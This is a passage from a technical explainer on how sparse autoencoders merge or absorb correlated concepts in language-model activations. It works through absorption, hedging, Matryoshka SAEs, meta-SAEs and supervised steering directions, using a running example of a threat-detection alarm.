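The best-known real example comes from an SAE with about 16,000 latents for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Latent 1085's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the spelling information.

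The researchers tested whether the model uses that information by asking it for the first letter of "short". Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After they removed the part of the latent's direction that lies along the probe, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore used the information that "short" starts with S even though the latent that appeared to represent this fact was inactive.

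Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They probably underestimated it, since they counted a case only if the general latent did not activate and one other latent had a much larger effect than the rest. But they tested spelling, which has strict hierarchies, and looser relationships between concepts may produce fewer gaps.

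The engineer's three concepts don't form a hierarchy, because threats can be calm and recipes can be urgent. The risk comes from latents for specific kinds of threat. If an SAE has a latent for hijacked accounts, its general threat latent may not activate on "Log out now, someone is using your account". An alarm on the general latent would then miss one of the clearest threats on the engineer's list every time.

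### Latents for frequent combinations

Sparsity can also favor a latent for "urgent threat" when neither concept implies the other. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) gave an example with three latents and three features. Two of the features are common and often occur together, and the third is rare. The correct dictionary has one latent per feature, so two latents are active whenever the common features occur together. An alternative dictionary has one latent for the first common feature alone, one for the second alone and one for the combination. Only one of these latents is active when either or both common features are present, but no latent is left for the rare feature.

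Suppose the loss includes a penalty λ for each active latent. In the invented text, 3% of sentences contain an urgent threat, so a combination latent reduces the loss by 0.03λ on average. If the rare feature occurs in a fraction q of sentences with strength 1, leaving it out adds q to the squared error but removes a penalty of qλ, so the loss rises by q(1 − λ). With λ = 0.1, using the latent for the combination gives a lower loss if q is below about 0.0033, or one sentence in 300. A concept rarer than that could be left without a latent so that "urgent threat" can have one, even though the dictionary could already represent urgent threats.

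A wider SAE also has room for the rare feature, but it may use the extra latents for more combinations. If threat and urgency vary in strength, one latent might cover severe threats in a mildly urgent tone and another mild threats in a very urgent tone. Till uses this to explain why Bricken and colleagues found one latent for "the" in mathematical prose in an SAE with 512 latents, but separate ones for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra in an SAE with 16,384. Bricken and colleagues suggested that wider SAEs were getting closer to very fine-grained features inside the model. Till thinks the model more likely has one feature for "the" and others for the topic, and that the wider SAE learns separate latents for their combinations.

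Simulations show that training can produce latents for such combinations, though they don't show which explanation is right for a language model. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, every input was a pair such as a green circle or a red triangle, and SAEs learned latents for pairs instead of for colors and shapes. This setup is unusually favorable to combinations, since no color appears without a shape.

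The price of separate latents matters even more if the concepts already point in similar directions. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when an SAE should replace them with a single shared direction. Each concept's direction is a shared part v of length one plus an individual part of length α, with all these parts at right angles. If k of the concepts are present, separate latents reconstruct the input exactly at a price of kλ. One latent along v costs only λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The shared latent is therefore at least as good when

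λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

For an account warning with all three of the engineer's concepts, the threshold is 1.5α². This equals 1.5 if each pair of concepts has a cosine of 0.5, but only about 0.1 if the cosine is 0.94, as it is for warmth and empathy in the stories of Scherbakov and colleagues. A modest sparsity penalty would then be enough to merge the three concepts, even though the model's representations of them have small but real differences.

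The formula compares only two pure strategies, but a trained dictionary can contain both shared and individual directions. In simulations, SAEs with a top-k limit came close to the predicted switch in 12 of 16 settings. SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160m also showed the predicted pattern across families of related nouns. Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption too, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones, whereas in the "short" example a specific latent took over from the general one.

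### Comparing the failures

The engineer can use the different causes and symptoms to work out what has gone wrong:

| Failure | Cause | Effect of making the SAE wider | Symptom | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Too few latents for correlated features | Weaker | A latent also responds to a concept that has no latent of its own | The threat latent fires on urgent recipes |
| L0 too low | Too few active latents allowed | No cure if L0 stays the same | Most latents are mixed, some with negative components | The threat latent contains urgency, although urgency has its own latent |
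| Absorption | Sparsity, when one feature implies another | Stronger | A general latent is silent on some clear cases | The threat latent is silent on hijacked accounts |
| Combination latents | Sparsity, when features often occur together | More and narrower combinations | A latent fires on a combination, and others fire only on what remains | One latent covers urgent threats and another covers calm ones |

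The factorial test can reveal some of these failures. Hedging gives the threat latent a main effect of urgency. A latent for urgent threats has a positive interaction between threat and urgency, and a latent for calm threats has a negative one. The test could miss absorption, because all the threats in the eight sentences are hacked routers. If the threat latent responds normally to routers, only sentences about other threats will show where it fails to respond.

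The SAE's weights can also help distinguish hedging from absorption. Hedging adds the missing feature to both the encoder and the decoder of a latent. In absorption, the general latent keeps the correct decoder direction, but its encoder gains a negative component that switches it off when the specific feature is present. An encoder and decoder can also differ for other reasons, so a mismatch is a reason to test further but doesn't prove absorption.

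Narrowing an SAE tends to reduce absorption but worsen hedging, and widening it tends to do the reverse. Matryoshka SAEs, which contain smaller SAEs inside larger ones, have the same trade-off in a milder form.

### When correlated concepts stay separable

Correlation doesn't always prevent separation, as the simulations with enough latents showed. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that any dictionary must meet to be optimal under a squared-error loss with a penalty on total activity. These conditions depend less on how strongly two latents correlate than on how each one behaves while the other is off.

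For two latents, the condition is short. Let θ be the angle between their directions and let z be the activity of the urgency latent. Across all inputs on which the threat latent is off, consider the values of

z/(average of z) − 1

The number −cos θ must lie between the smallest and the largest of these values. The same must hold with the two latents exchanged.

In the invented text, the urgency latent is active at strength 1 on 5% of sentences, so its average is 0.05. Among sentences without a threat, it is sometimes off, which gives −1, and sometimes on, which gives 19. Since −cos θ is between −1 and 1, the pair passes at any angle, even though the two latents have a correlation of 0.58. A few urgent recipes and a few calm threats are enough for the pair to pass. It would pass even on the phishing emails described earlier if both latents were simply on or off, because about a fifth of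 the urgent emails contained no threatening language.

The result changes if urgency appears only in sentences with threats, because the urgency latent is then always off when the threat latent is off. The only value is then −1, so the pair can pass only if cos θ = 1, which would make the two directions identical. Dorrell concludes that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only when another one does. Absorption solves the problem by making the latents mutually exclusive, so that one covers hijacked accounts and the other covers all other threats. Splitting the general latent into many specific ones has the same effect.

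These conditions are necessary, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that an SAE will find the separate concepts, and they leave out the limits that a real encoder imposes. The SAE's width also matters. Representing an urgent threat takes 2 units of activity with two latents at right angles, each with activity 1, but only √2 with one latent pointing straight at the combination. If an SAE has latents to spare, adding one for the combination therefore lowers the loss. Dorrell shows that with unlimited width, an optimal dictionary can give every input its own latent. Separate latents for threat and urgency are most likely at some middle width, and nobody can say in advance what that width is for a given model.

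Dorrell tested the conditions on 3,700 of the more active latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. None of the roughly 14 million pairs violated them on the kind of web text used in training, but violations appeared on French and German text and on computer code. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loanwords fired so widely that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. An engineer who applies a general-purpose SAE to security alerts could run into the same problem. Latents that seem to depend on each other in the alerts may be independent in ordinary text.

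### What a merged latent has to match

Shi and colleagues argue that merged latents are errors only relative to a stated target, which also qualifies the other findings here. In a simulation, the target is the researchers' own list of features, but a language model has no such list.

If the goal is to describe activation vectors compactly, it may be correct to have a latent for urgent threats, or a threat latent that doesn't respond to threats about hijacked accounts. Both can belong to the dictionary with the lowest loss. Dorrell argues that feature splitting therefore gives no evidence about whether a model represents hierarchies, since minimizing the loss would break up a hierarchy anyway.

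The target could instead be the model's own features. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* calls for a definition of these features that depends only on the model's weights. An SAE's dictionary also depends on how often features occur together in its training text. An SAE trained on phishing emails and one trained on cookbooks could divide up threat and urgency differently, even for the same model. It is also unclear whether a model has a single correct dictionary. Zhang and colleagues note that separately trained SAEs decompose the same activation vectors inconsistently.

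The reply is more convincing for combinations than for absorption. Nobody has shown that a model treats "urgent threat" as two features rather than one, so a single latent for it might be accurate. For "short", the latent can be checked against the model's behavior. The model used the "starts with S" direction to name the first letter while latent 6510 was inactive, so the latent's activations don't match when the model represents that property.

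An alarm has the simpler task of flagging messages that people would call security threats. A threat latent that does not activate on hijacked accounts fails at this task, even if it helps reduce the SAE's loss. A researcher studying the model could relabel the latent "threats other than hijacked accounts", but would need evidence that the model itself distinguishes hijacked accounts from other threats.

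## Changing the sparse autoencoder or the model to separate concepts

A sparse autoencoder tends to merge correlated concepts if it has too few latents or if too few of them can be active at once, so the simplest remedies are to add latents or allow more of them to be active. Researchers have also changed the training loss, split trained latents into smaller parts, and trained language models whose units are easier to interpret.

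### More latents

If the engineer's SAE has no latent for urgency, a wider SAE may add one, and the threat latent can then lose the urgency it picked up through hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that width affected hedging far more than other design choices did. SAEs with a BatchTopK limit showed somewhat more hedging than SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty, and the choice of layer made little difference.

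The drawback is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. A threat latent could split into latents for phishing, leaked passwords and break-ins. An alarm would then have to monitor all of them, and would miss any threat whose latent the engineer had overlooked.

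Splitting is still easier to repair than merging. The engineer can add up the activity of several narrow latents, but the activity of a merged latent doesn't show how much came from the threat and how much from the urgency. When in doubt, choosing an SAE that is too wide therefore seems better than choosing one that is too narrow. But absorption tends to grow with width, so the engineer should test the threat latent on many kinds of threat after widening the SAE.

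### Choosing L0 from the decoder directions

An SAE also needs a suitable L0, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose with the help of the average absolute cosine between decoder directions:

c_dec = (sum of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs i < j) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Mixing concepts raises this average. For example, suppose one latent represents baking, another represents taxes, and the two features are at right angles. If both latents are pure, the cosine between them is zero. If each also contains 0.3 units of urgency, the cosine is 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08.

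The procedure is to train a series of SAEs that differ only in L0 and compare their c_dec. In simulations, c_dec was lowest at the true L0, but in a language model the minimum can be misleading. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec was nearly flat over a long range of L0, and its minimum fell within that range. The researchers therefore look for the elbow, the point just before c_dec rises steeply at low L0, and they base their rough guide of 200 for L0 on it.

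The best L0 depends somewhat on the type of SAE. In layer 12, c_dec was lowest at about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and at about 250–300 for JumpReLU SAEs. The JumpReLU SAEs also lost less classification accuracy when L0 was too high, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold. In a simulation, they settled near the true L0 under a wide range of sparsity penalties. An engineer who can't do many training runs may do better with JumpReLU SAEs.

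Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out a bad L0, and think it is most useful where no labelled tests exist, as with SAEs for biology models. c_dec averages over every pair of latents in the dictionary. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, and the latents for threat, urgency and command syntax form only three of them. An SAE with an excellent c_dec could therefore still merge these concepts, so the engineer has to run the factorial test on the latents.

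### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several smaller SAEs. The first 128 latents might form the innermost level, the first 512 the next one, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each level has to reconstruct the activation vector by itself, and the loss adds up the results:

loss = sum of β_m(‖h − ĥ_m‖² + λS_m) over all levels m

Here ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, S_m is their sparsity penalty, and β_m is the weight of the level, which is 1 in the standard version. (The formula leaves out a term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.)

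The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE discourage absorption. In an ordinary SAE, a more specific latent can represent the threat on hijacked accounts, leaving the general threat latent inactive. Suppose the innermost level of a Matryoshka SAE contains only the general latent, and a hijacked account adds two features at right angles, each with strength 1. This level has a squared error of 2 if the general latent is inactive and 1 if it represents the threat, so training favors keeping it active.

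But the innermost level is also a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. It can reduce its error further by tilting the threat latent towards hijacked accounts, and the full SAE uses the same tilted latent. Chanin and colleagues noticed that absorption subtracts the specific features from the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds them. They therefore tried to make the two effects cancel by changing β_m.

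In their simulation, one general feature was present on 25% of inputs, and each of three specific features was present on 15% of those inputs. The innermost level had a single latent, which learned the general feature. When the innermost level's loss had a weight of 0, which gives an ordinary SAE, this latent showed absorption. When the latent was trained only on that loss, it showed hedging. With a weight of 0.25, the SAE learned almost exactly the right features.

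The researchers then trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and ten random starts for each setting. They gave the full SAE a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step inward. With a constant of about 0.75, which makes the innermost weight about 0.32, the SAEs beat both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on classification from a few latents, on feature splitting, and on a test that removes one concept and checks the effect on others. Absorption also stayed fairly low. Higher constants did better on a related test of removing unwanted concepts, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

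Reweighting balances two errors without removing the cause of either. The right weight also depends on how often the features occur together, and Chanin and colleagues show that a single weight can't always balance every feature. The engineer has a further problem because threat and urgency don't form a hierarchy. A nested loss can keep a general threat latent active on hijacked accounts, but merging threats with urgency still lowers the loss at an inner level with few latents.

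Martin-Linares and Ling tried to find which latents in a Matryoshka SAE are worth keeping. They scored each latent in the innermost level by multiplying its activity by how sensitive the language model's prediction loss was to a change along the latent's direction. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total score, copied only the encoder directions of this set into a new SAE, and trained everything else from scratch. After seven rounds of this process on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had survived the last two selections.

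New SAEs built around these 197 encoder directions had less absorption than standard Matryoshka SAEs and did better on RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of a thing, such as a city's country, can be changed without changing others. However, the new SAEs' latents were much harder for language models to explain at the lowest L0, and finding the 197 latents took seven full training runs. The RAVEL result suggests somewhat better separation, but the researchers didn't measure hedging, so it is unclear whether the method would help with concepts like threat and urgency.

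### Making interpretability part of the objective

The usual SAE loss has no term for whether a latent represents one concept. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* adds one. The rate is the average number of active latents, the distortion is the average squared error, and the polysemanticity of a dictionary with n latents is

P = (1/n) × sum over latents of (1 − the latent's largest squared cosine with any true concept)

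P is zero if every latent points along a single concept. A latent that mixes two perpendicular concepts equally contributes 1 − ½ = 0.5 to the sum.

The paper proves that a stricter limit on P can never lower the best achievable rate at a given distortion, or the best achievable distortion at a given rate. This is because a stricter limit only removes dictionaries from consideration, and the best of the remaining ones can't be better than the best of all. The proof doesn't show how much the limit raises the rate or distortion, if at all.

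The paper's calculation assumes that concepts are either on or off, their directions are at right angles, latents combine them with weights of 0 or 1, and the SAE has no biases. If every latent represents one concept, each occurrence of a concept either activates a latent, which counts toward the rate, or adds 1 to the squared error, which is the distortion. The rate and the distortion therefore add up to the average number of concepts per input.

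Take the invented text from earlier, with calm threats in 2% of sentences, urgent threats in 3% and urgency without a threat in 2%. Suppose a third topic, say football, appears in another 10% and never together with the other two. The possible dictionaries then compare as follows:

| Latents | Rate | Distortion | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, football | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Urgent threat, football | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
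| Threat, urgency, football | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

With only two latents, a dictionary that merges threat and urgency has fewer active latents and a lower error than one that doesn't. But the merged latent doesn't activate on threats that aren't urgent, so an alarm based on it would miss them. Avoiding this requires a third latent and a higher rate.

The paper concludes that mixing is largely a problem with the training data. In the example, if calm threats made up 4% of sentences instead of 2%, the merged dictionary would have a distortion of 0.06, worse than the 0.05 for separate latents. The engineer could therefore try training an SAE on extra reports of calm breaches and extra urgent recipes. This takes less effort than the other remedies, but the paper doesn't test it on a language model.

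It also argues that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, and that correlation is at best a proxy for this. But its analysis assumes an SAE without biases. Most SAEs have biases, and in the simulations described earlier, SAEs with biases didn't mix independent features. So correlation is still the better guide to when concepts will mix.

The paper's experiment used artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions. Adding a penalty on mixing to top-k SAEs lowered P but raised the error at a given rate, as the theory predicts. P is hard to use on a language model, mainly because calculating it requires the true concept directions, which the engineer is trying to find. None of nine common benchmark scores clearly followed the predicted tradeoff, so P has no obvious substitute.

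### Splitting latents with a second SAE

Another approach is to look for smaller parts within the latents of a trained SAE. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It writes each direction as a sum of a few meta-latents, just as an ordinary SAE writes an activation vector as a sum of a few latents.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced the meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents explained 55% of the variance of 49,152 decoder directions from an SAE for GPT-2. It split a latent for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A latent for urgent threats might similarly split into a threat part and an urgency part.

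A small set of shared parts explains 55% of the variance among a much larger set of latents, which is good evidence that the latents aren't independent. The remaining 45% may include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Like an ordinary SAE, a meta-SAE is trained to reconstruct its input accurately from few active parts, so it can also merge or absorb parts.

The split doesn't show why the latent was mixed, either. A latent could split into threat and urgency whether hedging had mixed urgency into a threat latent or the latent represented a composite that the model really uses. The engineer would still need the factorial test to tell the two cases apart.

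*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) works in the opposite direction, describing the latents of a small SAE as sums of latents from a much larger one. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to various uses of "transform". It was a mixture of latents from a dictionary of 131,072, which separately represented the word itself, the idea of change, electrical transformers, geometric transformations and the Transformers franchise. This looks more like a repair of a polysemantic latent than the Einstein example does, because these meanings don't form a single concept.

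### Whether there is a correct set of parts

If a large dictionary can explain the latents of a small one, and a small dictionary can explain many of the latents of a large one, it isn't clear which has the right units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves no feature out) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). The Einstein latent is not atomic.

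The usual loss doesn't guarantee any of this. Suppose a layer has just two features, at right angles, whose strengths follow independent Gaussian distributions with a variance of 1. The correct dictionary has two directions. Compare it with a dictionary of 1,000 directions spread evenly over a half-turn, and let the coefficients in both be positive or negative. Every activation vector lies within 0.09° of one of the 1,000 directions, so a single active latent reconstructs it with an average error of less than a millionth of the variance. The two dictionaries compare as follows:

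| | Two true directions | 1,000 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Average total activity | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 0.0000016 |

The larger dictionary has the lower loss unless the sparsity penalty is tiny, even though 998 of its directions correspond only to combinations of the two features in the layer.

In practice, SAEs that differ only in their random starting values learn different features, as Peng and colleagues note. Part of the reason may be L0, the average number of latents active at once. When Martin-Linares and Ling repeatedly restarted training, few of the selected latents survived from round to round at an L0 of 20–80, but many more did at 160 or 320. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend an L0 of about 200 for the same model, which is between those two higher values.

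### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues think that a correct set of parts exists despite this instability. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K directions, which they call atoms, from a fixed list of M. They also require that no small group of these directions is close to redundant. If the atoms occur in enough combinations, the list is unique in the strong sense that any shorter list that describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once.

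This is consistent with the Gaussian example, where the 1,000 directions describe the vectors only approximately and are so close together that neighbouring ones are nearly redundant. The theory's assumptions exclude such dictionaries, but ordinary SAE training allows them.

Their recovery principle covers SAEs that are too small to hold every atom. It guarantees that a nearly optimal dictionary with m latents contains a close match for atom i whenever

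p_i ≥ C·T(m)

where p_i is how often the atom is active and T(m) is the sum of these frequencies for all atoms outside the m most common. The principle also requires that each atom sometimes appears without each of the others. Threat and urgency pass this condition, since there are calm threats and urgent recipes. A wide enough SAE with a suitable L0 should therefore separate them if the model stores them as atoms.

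It is hard to say how wide the SAE should be, because C is unknown. The guarantee is also weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers on the order of √m atoms in a dictionary of size m, or about 100 out of 10,000, ignoring constants. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than this.

Researchers can test the theory's predictions without knowing the atoms. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal components, the overlap was at most 15% and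 usually close to zero.

Another prediction is that general latents lost through splitting should return in still larger SAEs. The latent for texts that start with "a" did this in one of the models. The table gives the share of texts with each beginning on which it was active:

| SAE width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
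| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active in most of those cases instead of the general latent. At 131,072, the general and specific latents were active together.

The largest SAEs could also use 128 latents per text, compared with 32 for the small ones. When the researchers gave the small SAEs the same limit, the dip disappeared. This suggests that a tight limit on active latents causes much of the splitting, and that engineers should raise L0 along with the width.

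These results strengthen the case for wide SAEs, since most researchers had expected latents to keep splitting. But the results come from embedding models, and a language model's activation vectors for single tokens may behave differently. A latent that persists across widths also isn't necessarily atomic, because two concepts that nearly always occur together could stay merged in every dictionary that researchers have the compute to train.

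### Models trained to have readable units

All of these methods leave the language model unchanged. The alternative is to train a model whose own units are easier to interpret, but only some people can afford to do that.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the model itself to separate concepts. They forced most of its weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others, and then removed every part of the model not needed for a given simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar prediction loss, and often contained neurons that matched natural concepts. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of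 millions of nonzero weights.

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) changed the units instead of the connections. Each unit in the model's MLP blocks combines two values between 0 and 1, A and B, as either A·B ("A and B") or A·(1 − B) ("A but not B"). A unit for urgent threats could then make the combination explicit by having one value for the threat and one for the urgency.

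The values are readable only if they are usually close to 0 or 1, so Oskin added a penalty on v(1 − v) for each value v. This made most of the values constant. The reason is that, for a value with mean μ,

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance of v

A perfect detector that is 1 on 5% of tokens has a penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 − 0.0475 = 0, but so does a value that is always 0. Oskin fixed this by also penalizing any value whose variance is below 0.003.

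In the best version, 78% of the values in the MLP blocks were usually close to 0 or 1 but still varied with the input. The same was true of 50% of the values in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Oskin reports that the model performed about as well as a conventional one, but it had only 125 million parameters, and Oskin trained each version only once. The 78% figure is also sensitive to the variance cutoff, because many values are just above it.

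More importantly, this measure doesn't test whether a unit represents one concept. A unit that switches cleanly to 1 for both Korean text and HTTP requests would pass. When Oskin looked at what the MLP units add to the model's predictions, only 39% favored a category of words that a person could name. The variance rule may also make rare concepts harder to isolate. A perfect detector for a concept that appears on fewer than about 0.3% of tokens has a variance below 0.003, so training would push it to respond to other things too.

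Oskin also tried a penalty on units that fire together. It concentrated a concept that had been spread over 562 units into one unit, with no loss in prediction quality. But the same penalty could make threat and urgency harder to separate. These concepts often occur together, so accurate units for them would often fire together too, and training could lower the penalty by merging them into one unit for urgent threats.

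## Separating named concepts with labelled examples and edits

An engineer who can name the concepts in advance can label examples of them instead of relying on an SAE to have latents that match. The simplest method is to average the activation vectors of messages that mention a threat, then subtract the average for messages that don't. Researchers often use this difference of means for steering. But it includes every concept that is more common in one group than in the other. Messages that mention a threat tend to be urgent, so the difference includes urgency as well as threat.

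### How a plain contrast goes wrong

Suppose urgency appears in 80% of threat messages and 20% of others, and imperatives appear in 70% and 30%. Let the three concept directions have length one and lie at right angles, and let b be the average of everything else in the activation vector, the same for both groups. The average threat message is then

b + w_S + 0.8w_U + 0.7w_C

and the average of the others is b + 0.2w_U + 0.3w_C, so the difference is

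w_S + 0.6w_U + 0.4w_C

Its length is √(1 + 0.36 + 0.16), or about 1.23, so its cosine with the threat direction is 1/1.23 = 0.81. Collecting more messages of the same kind won't raise the cosine, because the calculation already uses exact averages.

These are the weights of the sum unit from the eight-sentence test, so this direction also can't separate a calm threat from an urgent command about something harmless.

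The same thing happens with real data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes a direction for age computed from examples in which the old people were mostly men. Steering an image generator along it changed people's apparent gender as well as their age. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found a less visible confound in a task where models decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. When the models succeeded on contradictions, they had almost always answered "contradiction", and when they failed, they had answered "entailment". A vector computed from successes and failures therefore captured which label the model preferred rather than how well it reasoned. Using the leading principal component instead of the difference of means didn't help,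 and steering with it reduced accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%.

### Balanced examples and joint regression

If urgency and imperatives are equally common in both groups, as in the eight-sentence design, their terms cancel and the difference of means is exactly w_S. To get the same balance from existing messages, the engineer can sort them into the four combinations of tone and grammar, subtract the non-threat average from the threat average within each, and average the four differences.

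The rarest combinations limit how precise this is. If tone and grammar are independent within each group, 1,000 threat messages contain only about 60 that are both calm and not imperative, and 1,000 other messages contain only about 60 urgent commands.

Regression uses all the messages at once. It fits

h = b + s·w_S + u·w_U + c·w_C + error

by choosing the vectors that make the squared error smallest. To see why this works, suppose half of the messages mention a threat, and compute a difference of means for each label separately. Each difference is a mixture of the same three directions:

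| Contrast | Amount of w_S | Amount of w_U | Amount of w_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat minus no threat | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Urgent minus calm | 0.6 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Command minus statement | 0.4 | 0.24 | 1 |

These are three equations in three unknown vectors. Adding 1.75 times the threat contrast, −0.94 times the urgency contrast and −0.48 times the command contrast gives w_S, apart from rounding. Because of the correlations, the estimate of w_S has 1.75 times the variance it would have with balanced data, so the engineer needs about 75% more messages for the same precision.

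Both methods correct only for labelled concepts. If most of the threat messages are about banking and nobody has labelled the topic, the threat direction will still contain some banking. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured the effect of this kind of skew on ten concepts, using training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. One averaging method, grand-mean centering, produced steering vectors whose cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849, and its score on a steering benchmark fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction using topic labels raised the score to 0.583. A projection that used only the concept labels reached 0.543, so some protection is possible even against an unlabelled confound.

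### Probes

A probe reverses the regression by predicting the label from the activation vector. If urgent training messages are more likely to contain threats, the best probe will usually use urgency as evidence of a threat.

How much weight the least-squares probe gives to urgency and command syntax depends on the noise. Suppose every direction in the activation vector also contains random variation with a variance of 0.25, the same as that of the threat label. The probe then gives urgency 0.37 times the weight it gives the threat, and command syntax 0.22 times. These relative weights shrink to zero as the noise disappears, and approach 0.6 and 0.4, the proportions in the difference of means, as it grows. On balanced data they are zero at any noise level. High accuracy on ordinary messages therefore doesn't show that a probe has separated the concepts.

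The direction to read also differs from the direction to add if the concepts overlap. Suppose w_S and w_U have a cosine of 0.5. Reading h along w_S gives s + 0.5u, so urgency leaks into the result even though w_S is exactly right. Reading along

(w_S − 0.5w_U)/0.75

gives s alone, because this vector has a dot product of 1 with w_S and 0 with w_U. An engineer who wants to make the model react as if there were a threat should add w_S, while an alarm should use the corrected vector.

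### Supervised dictionaries

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, extended the idea from one direction to a whole dictionary. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Their dictionary has one vector for every value of every attribute, and it approximates an activation as

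h ≈ overall average + v(recipient) + v(repeated name) + v(order)

The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences with Mary as the recipient, minus the overall average. This is another difference of means, and it works here because the researchers chose the three attributes independently. When attributes are not independent, they recommend fitting all the vectors jointly by least squares. Each vector is then the average of what remains after subtracting the other attributes' contributions. The engineer needs this joint fit for threats, which are usually urgent.

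The researchers use the dictionary to edit one attribute. To change the recipient from Mary to Alex, they subtract the vector for Mary and add the one for Alex. They then compare the model's next word with the one it gives after a more reliable replacement, in which they copy in the activation from a sentence where Alex is the recipient.

The appendix reports a second test with clearer results. A small model trained on children's stories was given a text about a child who loves one kind of animal and one sport, ending just after "both". Copying the activation from a story with a different animal made the model rank the new animal above the other five in 77.1% of cases. Editing with the supervised vectors did so in 73%. The model still ranked the correct sport first in 82.8% of cases, compared with 85.5% without an edit, so the edit had little effect on the sport. Swapping up to eight latents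 of an SAE trained on the same kind of stories didn't reproduce the full effect.

Labels can also reveal a concept that an SAE has missed. In sentences with a repeated name and a recipient's name, one attention head in GPT-2 small represents both names in the same activation, but the vectors for the recipients are somewhat longer. SAEs trained on these sentences had a reasonably good latent for up to 85% of the recipients' names and for no more than about 10% of the repeated names. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the recipient vectors, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. Similarly, an SAE could miss a threat signal that is weaker than the signal for an urgent tone, while a joint regression still finds it.

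The main weakness is that someone has to choose the attributes. Makelov and colleagues also tried describing each sentence by its first, second and third names, which seems just as natural, but the resulting dictionary approximated the model's behavior badly. A supervised dictionary for threat, urgency and command syntax would fail in the same way if the model represents these messages using different attributes.

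### Swapping one concept between two inputs

An edit can also take its values from a second input. Let q be a direction of length one. The swap replaces how far one activation vector extends along q with how far the other does:

h_new = h_base + (q·h_source − q·h_base)q

With several directions, the same formula swaps a subspace. A researcher can choose the subspace in advance or learn it from examples. To learn it, the researcher adjusts the directions until the model's output after a swap matches its output on a real input in which only the target concept has changed.

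Take "Ana will replace the dusty router at some point" as the base and "Ana will replace the hacked router this very second" as the source. If q is w_S, the swap adds exactly one unit of threat and leaves the sentence calm. If q is the confounded direction from the plain contrast, the swap adds

1.05w_S + 0.63w_U + 0.42w_C

The calm statement has now gained some urgency. It has also become partly a command, although neither sentence is one.

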